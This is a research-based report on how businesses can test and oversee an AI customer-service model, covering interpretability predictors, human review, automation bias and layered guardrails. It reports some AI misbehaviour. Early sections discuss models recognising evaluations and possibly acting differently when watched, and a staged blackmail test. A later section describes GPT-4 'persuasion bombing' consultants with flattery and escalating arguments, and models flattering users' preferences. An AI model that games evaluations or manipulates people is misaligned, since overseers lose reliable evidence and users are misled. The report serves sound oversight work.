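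These percentages are rough, since the tool's descriptions can be false. Coding problems and everyday chats also differ in many ways besides one being a test, which may explain part of the contrast. The figures also do not show that the model behaved differently when it suspected it was being tested.

For refund emails the problem is probably small, because a model has no obvious reason to state the return window more accurately in a test than to a customer. Even if the model recognised 26% of the test messages and answered all of those perfectly, but made errors at its normal rate on the rest, a measured error rate of 2% would mean a true rate of only 2.7%. A test is also harder to recognise if it uses real messages, sent through the same software with the same instructions as in normal use, rather than invented customers called "Test User" with the order number 12345.

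Evaluation awareness matters more when a business tests for misconduct. A retailer that lets its model issue refunds might stage a conversation in which a customer offers a bribe or claims to be the chief executive. Such conversations often look staged. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had an opportunity for blackmail and behaved well, but the description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A good result on a test that looks staged is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real situation.

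### Predicting failures from internal measurements

A model's internals might predict its behaviour on new messages better than its behaviour on familiar ones does. Huang and colleagues developed a method called counterfactual simulation to make such predictions. In the price task, the model must decide whether an item's price falls between a lower and an upper limit. The researchers first look for the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copy a candidate part from one run into another, and if the second run's answer changes as it should, they have found the right part. To judge the answer to a new prompt, they copy the same part from the new run into runs on several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If those answers change as expected, the model is probably using its normal method, and its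 new answer is probably right.

With the altered currency format, this method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for both the model's confidence and an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It was the best method in 8 of 10 tests with altered prompts. But it requires researchers to know at least part of how the model solves the task, and nobody knows that about how a model writes a refund email.

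Later work on computer code gave more mixed results. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted the methods to predict when a model's verdict on a program was wrong. For one model, a related method beat the alternatives when the programming language changed, but this advantage did not hold consistently for a second model or for a different set of programming problems.

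The clearest case of learning something from a model's internals that ordinary tests could not reveal comes from a toy setting. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, correctly nested, or had unequal numbers. A model could therefore get every answer right by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. All 270 scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, but they disagreed on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not correctly nested.

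Li and colleagues found that attention patterns on familiar strings helped to predict which rule a model would follow on new ones. The patterns did not have to cause the behaviour, however. When the researchers disabled attention in models with one type of pattern associated with the nesting rule, the models followed that rule more often. An internal sign can therefore help to predict behaviour even if it would explain it poorly. A tester who thought to try the string "))((" could also have learned which rule a model followed without looking inside it.

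The AIMO Interpretability Challenge applies the idea to hard mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem were changed. Guessing is right half the time. In the organisers' early trials, a probe on activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. The workshop on the competition is scheduled for 11 December 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website.

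*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about these numbers. It attributes the 58% to the choice of the best-performing layer, since the probe averaged 50% across all layers. Picking the best layer benefits from luck in the same way as picking the best of 20 prompts. The team's own entry uses activations to estimate a problem's difficulty and predicts that success on easier problems will survive changes. It was right in 10 of 14 hidden cases for small models, where a fixed guess for each model got 9, and in 14 of 21 on the main track, where fixed guesses got 12. On a different collection of problems, success on the easier ones was instead less likely to survive.

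The team also found that many of the failures came from adding a statement that contradicts the rest of the problem. In a separate trial, they gave such problems to one of the small models 274 times. It never pointed out the contradiction, and 44% of the time it gave the answer to the original problem. This behavioural test exposed a weakness that the team's internal measurements were not designed to capture. The retailer could add self-contradictory messages to its tests, such as one from a customer who gives two different delivery dates.

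Internal measurements may also add less than they seem to. Villuri and colleagues studied a very small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". A probe on the model's activations could separate the two halves almost perfectly (AUROC 0.96). But the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" already separated them with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the cut-off between the two words raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model 13 times larger, the probe's advantage over the output scores nearly vanished. A business whose provider supplies token probabilities should therefore try those before internal measurements.

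Other results are more favourable to probes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once and then left unchanged outperformed the models' own confidence for all six models tested, on all three kinds of unfamiliar input. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) reports that small disturbances to the activations change wrong answers more easily than right ones. This difference is less useful for popular misconceptions, because those wrong answers are also hard to change.

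Most of these studies compare internal measurements with other ways of judging a single answer, such as the model's confidence, rather than with a good test set. A test set that included typos would have shown directly that accuracy on the price task fell from 96% to 80%, but not which future answers will be wrong. An internal measurement might identify some of those, though it also needs testing on the kind of messages the model will receive.

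Studying a model's internals could also help people decide what to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers can use an account of a model's workings to predict failures, then build new tests for them. If developers suspected that the policy has less influence on replies to very long messages, the retailer could add 300 such messages to its evaluation set and count the errors. It could learn whether the prediction was right without seeing the activations or believing the explanation.

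## Human review: what reviewers catch and what they let through

A good test set lets the retailer estimate how often its model is wrong, but it doesn't stop wrong replies from reaching customers. Many businesses rely on human review, in which a person reads an output and can change or reject it before anyone uses it. In one large experiment, reviewers caught about four-fifths of the errors they could find by comparing two numbers, but fewer than a third of those that required them to apply a rule.

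### The reviewer's task

Suppose an employee reviews the draft about the boots. She has to decide which statements need checking, look for the evidence, and then approve, edit or reject the draft. Nothing in the text helps her decide what to check. The grammar is perfect, the tone is friendly, and the reasoning is sound, since six weeks is less than 60 days. The 60-day limit is plausible too, because plenty of shops accept returns for that long. To find the error, she has to compare that number with the policy. If she doesn't have the policy open, she has to notice that the number differs from the one she remembers, perhaps after an afternoon of similar emails.

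Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that a reader of AI-generated text must first work out what kind of statement each sentence is, because facts, inferences and opinions need different checks. In the boots reply, "we accept returns within 60 days" is a promise that the reviewer has to check against the policy, while "we hope you find a pair you love" needs no check.

The review can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). The employee might never suspect that the figure is wrong. If she does, she might not check it, or she might check it against an outdated page. Blanchard and colleagues note that people busy with a task seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them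 to.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the employee sends the 60-day reply because the model wrote it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the retailer's guardrail puts a green tick on every reply that passes. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 20 of the 9,330 ticked replies would be wrong, and an employee who trusts the tick would send them all.

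However, skipping a check is sometimes sensible, when the check would cost more than the errors it prevents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on a short financial brief for which checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, though not in the pattern the theory predicts.

People also respond to a tool's error rate, but perhaps too weakly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the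 demonstration, it would have been worth 45 cents to them after one failure and 25 after five, a much larger drop. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own skill. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. So an employee who sees the model get a simple date wrong may not become much more suspicious of its other work.

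### Errors caught and missed

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure they believed an AI had extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on the same task. How well participants did depended heavily on the kind of error.

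| Error in the figure | Share caught | Similar error at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as two digits confused | 82% | An order number with two digits swapped |
| Real number from the wrong row or column of the table | About 77% | The delivery date of a different order |
| Number that does not meet the definitions for the task | 31% | A refund for boots that were in a sale |

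People missed more than two-thirds of the last kind of error even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In another case, recognising that the figure was correct required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants did so. If the retailer's model made 200 errors a month, a reviewer who caught 82% would miss 36, and one who caught 31% would miss 138.

Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy from the last seven tables, and participants were right about two-thirds of the time. That is only modestly better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure, since four of the seven were wrong. Participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that most of them saw no reason to slow down at the errors.

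Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. The retailer may have unintentionally built the same situation into its software. If an employee can approve a draft with one click but has to rewrite it to reject it, she will probably approve more drafts. A "reject" button that sends the draft to a colleague or back to the model would remove the difference in effort.

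Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%, and they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small, but Beck and colleagues also suspect that people were already trying and found the task hard. Attitudes to AI made more of a difference than the bonus did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

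Reviewers often don't know how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was correct, failed visibly, or contained a silent defect, an error with no obvious sign. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. An employee who checks the boots reply for typos and rudeness is also running a generic check, and may feel she has reviewed it properly.

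A better display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A business that measures only its reviewers' speed and satisfaction could therefore wrongly conclude that a new display helps them catch more errors.

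### Experts and ordinary working conditions

Most participants in such experiments know little about the subject and lose nothing if they are wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, those with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. The retailer's staff know the policy and deal with the complaints, so they may do better than strangers paid by the task.

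Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

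Errors are also rarer in an ordinary business than in these experiments, which makes reviewing harder. More than half of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the radiology study, whereas only about 2% of the retailer's drafts might be. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare, and miss a disproportionate share of them. Detection rates from the laboratory could therefore be too high for the retailer, even if its staff are more expert. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the rarity of errors lowers detection more than expertise raises it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

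### When explanations help and when they persuade

Suppose the employee's screen shows the draft with a note that the boots qualify because six weeks is within the 60-day window. The note makes the draft more convincing but gives her nothing to check it against. If the screen instead shows the policy sentence containing "30 days", she can see the error in seconds.

In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, explanations alone could increase people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. In one study, explanations also led people to rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when there were citations or noticeable inconsistencies. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can also reduce over-reliance if they make checking the AI's output easy compared with solving the problem alone.

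A citation is useful only if the reviewer can quickly find the relevant passage and reads it. A link to 40 pages of terms and conditions may only look reassuring, as many of the footnotes in the consulting firms' reports did. Citations also don't show what a summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes showing lawyers both the unsupported claims in a summary and the facts it omits.

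Showing people the model's own uncertainty has had disappointing results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with an AI assistant. One group saw no uncertainty information, and three groups saw it at different levels of detail. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, with no significant difference between the groups, and was highest in the group without the information. The paper suggests that models' estimates are often overconfident, so showing them may not warn people when they most need it. One participant reported checking carefully by web search and feeling very confident in the answers, but half of them were wrong.

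General warnings have little effect either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much when they saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. The retailer could write such a description from its test results. A note on the relevant drafts could warn staff that the model makes more errors when customers ask "is it too late?".

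### Arguing with the model

A doubtful reviewer might ask the model whether it is sure. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this while using GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse an imaginary clothing company and recommend one of its brands for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick examined all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts and the model's replies.

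When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model typically gave more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and said it was making an effort, but it did not change its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the model used a wider range of arguments and appeals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

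The study shows how one older model defended its answers, but Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds as a result. Bengio and colleagues report the opposite fault, that models often give answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. A model might therefore defend a wrong return window or abandon a correct one, and its reply would not be good evidence in either case. The researchers mainly advise individual users to check facts outside the chat, which for the employee means opening the policy.

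### How often people check

In a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use. Their answers may not match what reviewers actually did.

Even a compulsory check does not ensure that anyone reads carefully. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built for reviewing scientific literature, which stops at three points until the user approves its work. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more. The survey measured attitudes, so it does not show how many participants approved something they had not read.

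Human review also shows signs of strain among the people who build the models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects had more code but fewer human review comments per line than before. Cleaner code could partly explain this, but the trend is worrying. Scientific peer review has let errors through as well. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

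Hospitals are a closer comparison with the retailer, because many now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Staff often discard these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health workers in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in pilot projects, and reported that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. These reviewers were not accepting whatever the model wrote. But a doctor may discard a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, so low use does not show that doctors catch the factual errors in the drafts they send.

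Review can also use up the time the model was supposed to save. The scoping review found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts had lightened their work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a large rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-written reply than they would need to write one themselves. A retailer that counts only the minutes saved on drafting would miss the time spent on editing.

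### Legal duties to involve a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act is vague about how much understanding this takes. Knowing a system's limitations is different from knowing why it gave a particular answer, so good test results could probably supply much of what an overseer needs.

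Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that an organisation publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest. A consulting firm's public report on hospital staffing could fall under this rule. The organisation must disclose the use of AI unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Article 50(4) itself sets no minimum standard for the review.

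Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 14 is among the high-risk rules that the European Commission proposed to delay, so a business should check that article's current start date.

Other areas of law can make review necessary without mentioning it, as Air Canada's liability for its chatbot shows. Blanchard and colleagues add that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations. The courts treated these cases as the lawyers' failure to verify their work and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

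### Responsibility without control

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often cannot do the checking that such rules expect of them. The rule then makes a flawed system look acceptable, and an organisation adopts one it would otherwise have rejected. The retailer would make this mistake if it used an employee's review of every "is it too late?" reply to justify releasing a model that gets 8% of them wrong. If she catches half of the errors, 4% of the customers who ask still receive a wrong answer.

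Naito summarises Madeleine Elish's criticism that a person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the retailer gives one employee 40 hours a month to approve all 10,000 replies, or about 14 seconds each. When the 60-day reply goes out, the log shows her approval. Her manager can blame her for carelessness, although no one could have checked every reply against the policy in that time.

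Reviewers should still bear some responsibility. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that in high-stakes work, people might also defer to a model to protect themselves from blame. Employees would be tempted to do this if the retailer punished mistakes made by overriding the model but excused mistakes made by following it. It would be fairer to hold the employee responsible for the checks she has time to make, and the manager for giving her enough time.

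Green's criticism is strongest against a business that assumes its reviewers will catch errors. He wants government agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. A business can apply the same standard by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch and changing the reviewers' task if they catch too few.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A reviewer who has already made a decision can compare the model's answer with it. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The employee could first see only the customer's message, the order and the policy, and choose "can return" or "too late". If she chose "too late", a draft telling the customer to go ahead with the return would contradict her decision.

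A short program can do that comparison, so the method is more useful for points that need judgement. Before the draft appears, the employee could note what a good reply has to mention, such as the exclusion of sale items or the recent death of the customer's husband. These notes would also help the employee catch omissions.

The method takes more effort. According to Islam and colleagues, earlier work found that participants rated such designs less favourably than easier ones, even though the designs reduced over-reliance. Deciding first may also keep reviewers in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. The retailer could limit the extra work by using the method only for the kinds of message its model handles worst.

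### Planted errors

Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. An organisation can run one by mixing drafts with known errors into the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The software must stop every planted draft from reaching a customer, even if a reviewer approves it.

Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong drafts in a month and its reviewers catch 35. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 83%. If the model gets 200 real replies wrong, the retailer can expect to send about 60 of them. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. In the emissions experiment, an employer who planted only spelling mistakes would have measured a detection rate of 82%, even though reviewers caught only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions.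 It would therefore be better to plant real errors from past complaints than errors a manager invents.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a related check for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor selects a piece of work that AI helped to produce and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, the work stops until they can. The proposal still needs testing, but the retailer could try a small version with little effort. A supervisor could pick ten approved replies and ask the employee which line of the policy supports each one.

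### Limits on volume

None of these designs works if reviewers don't have enough time. Naito expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time that one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. At one minute each, 10,000 replies take 167 hours a month. If the retailer has only 80 hours, it can have about half of the replies read properly or give each one 29 seconds. In both cases more errors get through.

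Patent offices provide some evidence of the effects of time pressure. When a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Their work is very different from customer service, but it also requires looking for evidence against a well-written document.

Hiring more reviewers may help only temporarily. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the shortage by 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito therefore proposes capping how much work enters review. He designed the scheme for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where outsiders control how much work arrives, and he describes the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

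The retailer has an easier problem because it decides how many drafts its model writes. The New York health system had AI draft a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received a response. The unnecessary drafts added to the reviewers' work. The retailer could have the model draft only as many replies as its staff can check properly, and use fixed templates for common questions.

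## Combining guardrails, tests and reviewers

If the retailer has its model draft all 10,000 replies, its staff will not have time to read every one properly. They can read the replies that a guardrail flags and use test results to choose which others to read. This stops most of the wrong replies, but fewer than either layer's detection rate might suggest.

### From 200 wrong replies to 74

Suppose again that 200 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong. The guardrail flags 670 drafts, of which 180 are wrong, and passes 9,330, of which 20 are wrong. If the staff who read the flagged drafts catch 70% of the wrong ones, they correct 126 and approve the other 54. Those 54 go out along with the 20 that nobody reads, for a total of 74 wrong replies, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.74%. These inputs are illustrative, and a business would need to use its own measurements.

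The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that a reply takes one minute to read and four minutes to write.

| Arrangement | Staff time per month | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 200 |
| Staff read the 670 flagged drafts | 11 hours | 74 |
| Staff write their own replies to the 670 flagged messages | 45 hours | 20, plus any mistakes by staff |
| Staff read all 10,000 drafts, with no guardrail | 167 hours | 60 |

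Reading every draft takes 156 more hours than reading only the flagged ones and stops only 14 more errors. This comparison assumes that staff catch 70% of errors either way. They would probably catch a smaller share in a full review, where errors are rarer, so the gain would be even smaller.

The calculation also shows which layer to improve. A guardrail that caught 95% of errors instead of 90% would reduce the 74 wrong replies to 67. Reviewers who caught 90% instead of 70% would reduce them to 38.

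### What spot checks can find

The 20 errors among the unflagged replies are hard to find. If a supervisor reads a random 300 of the 9,330 each month, the chance that the sample contains none of the errors is about

(1 − 300/9,330)²⁰ = 52%.

If the supervisor also overlooks 30% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding nothing rises to 63%. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence, because by the 3/n rule it rules out only error rates above 1%, or more than 93 wrong replies. The supervisor would have to read about 1,300 replies, which takes nearly 22 hours, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 wrong ones.

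Spot checks are much better at revealing that a layer has stopped working. If a software update breaks the guardrail so that it passes every draft, about 2% of the unflagged replies will be wrong. A sample of 300 will then contain about six errors, and the chance that it contains none is only 0.2%.

### Which replies a person should read

The earlier sum for reading every reply also works for one kind of reply at a time. Reading is worthwhile if

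p × L × d > k,

where p is the chance of an error, L the loss if it goes out, d the chance that the reader catches it, and k the cost of reading.

Suppose a model gets 8% of its refund promises wrong when the customer asked "is it too late?". Each mistake costs $60, and a human reviewer catches 70% of them. Reviewing one of these promises costs 50 cents and saves an average of $3.36, so a person should review them. For other refund replies, with an error rate of 0.1%, review saves an average of only 4 cents, which is less than it costs.

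A product blurb that calls the boots "perfect for autumn walks" might have a 5% chance of containing a small mistake that costs $2. If a reviewer catches half of such mistakes, reading the blurb saves 5 cents on average, which is not worth the time. A mistake in a blurb that calls the boots waterproof could cost far more, because every buyer relies on the same claim. If 200 buyers would return their boots at a cost of $20 each, the loss is $4,000. Even with a 1% chance of error, reading that blurb saves $20 on average at the same catch rate.

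A guardrail's verdict changes p, the chance that a reply is wrong. At the illustrative rates, a flagged reply has a 27% chance of being wrong, and reading it saves about $11 on average. An unflagged reply has a 0.2% chance, so it is worth reading only if an error would cost more than about $330. The verdict can also be combined with the error rate for a particular kind of reply. If the guardrail passes a "too late" reply, the chance of error falls from 8% to about 0.9%, and reading it would save 38 cents on average, slightly less than the reading costs. But this assumes that the guardrail works as well on these replies as on others, and it may fail on the same messages that the model gets wrong.

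Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version of the rule that allows for mistakes made during review. If q is the chance that an output is correct and r is the chance that it is wrong after review, review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − k/L.

Suppose 1% of replies are wrong after review, including some that were correct until the reviewer changed them. Reviewing replies that were already 99.5% correct would then raise their error rate from 0.5% to 1%, even if the review were free.

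Firms already estimate these quantities. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses which of a model's content moderation decisions a person should review. They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the future business lost when customers leave. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so if reviewers are always right, a review pays for itself only when the model is more than about 64% likely to be wrong. For the retailer's refund promises, the threshold is 1.2%.

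A business that asks a model for p should not mention the cost of errors in the same prompt. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers and found that stating a high cost of errors changed the probabilities they gave. When ordinary code applied the same decision rule to both sets of probabilities, those obtained without stating the high cost led to smaller losses for all four reviewers. Even with those probabilities, the rule accepted at most 2.25% of the proposed changes at that cost, too few for a useful approval policy. The retailer would do better to estimate p from its test results where it can.

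If staff don't have time to read every reply that passes the test, they could start with those where a minute of reading does the most good. These may not be the replies most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways to choose 144 answers for review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other also considered how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how much harm it would do. Both selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the second selected about 102 that a simple procedure could correct from the evidence, compared with 43 for the first. The second also left more of the serious errors unread, because many of them were hard to correct. The retailer's staff can stop a bad reply without correcting it, so whether they will notice an error matters more than whether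 they can easily fix it.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule depends on a good estimate of p. When customers start asking about a new product, the retailer has no error rate for those replies. Even if 100 test replies contain no errors, the true rate could still be 3%, well above the 1.2% threshold. It therefore makes sense for staff to read these replies until about 250 have turned out correct.

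Losses that are very rare and very large are harder to handle. Suppose a reply could give safety advice that injures someone and costs the retailer $1 million. Reading the reply saves 70 cents on average if the chance of this is one in a million, which makes reading worthwhile, but only 7 cents if the chance is one in ten million, which does not. The retailer would need about 3 million tests without an error just to rule out a chance above one in a million, so the decision depends on a guess about the chance. Park and colleagues add that such a score can be treated as an expected saving only if losses simply add up. A hundred false promises might instead bring an investigation that costs far more than 100 times $60.

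Pass marks suit these cases better. Lonkar proposes a separate limit on each critical kind of mistake, and would automate the work only if tests show that the system is below every limit. Where no realistic test could show this, the retailer can bypass the model, for example by sending every message that mentions an injury straight to an employee.

### Why the miss rates do not multiply

The retailer sends 74 wrong replies a month, although its guardrail misses only 10% of wrong replies and its reviewers miss only 30% of those they see. Staff never see the 20 wrong replies that the guardrail passes, and they overrule the guardrail on the other 54. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 3%, or 6 replies a month, but that calculation doesn't apply when either check alone can let a reply out. To do better, the retailer would have to pay for staff to read every reply, and send a reply only if both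 the guardrail and the reader passed it.

Even then, the figure of 6 would be right only if the two layers' misses were unrelated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

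Consider a case with 200 wrong replies, where the guardrail misses 10% of them and the reader misses 30%. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 3%, or 6 replies. If the correlation is 0.3, both miss about 7%, or 14 replies. In the worst case, the reader misses everything the guardrail misses, and 20 wrong replies go out.

Layers can miss the same error simply because they rely on the same information. If the policy file gives an outdated return window, the model, the guardrail and the employee will all use it, and a fourth layer that reads the same file would not catch the error.

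### When language models make the same mistakes

Many guardrails are themselves language models and often fail on the same cases as the models they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

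A panel of models therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Kohli calculates the number of independent votes that a panel is worth as

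n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the effect.

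A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them gave.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

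It still seems better to check a model's work with a different model than with the same one. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when they did not know who had written each answer. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and scripts. One review by the model that had written the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the best of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being different.

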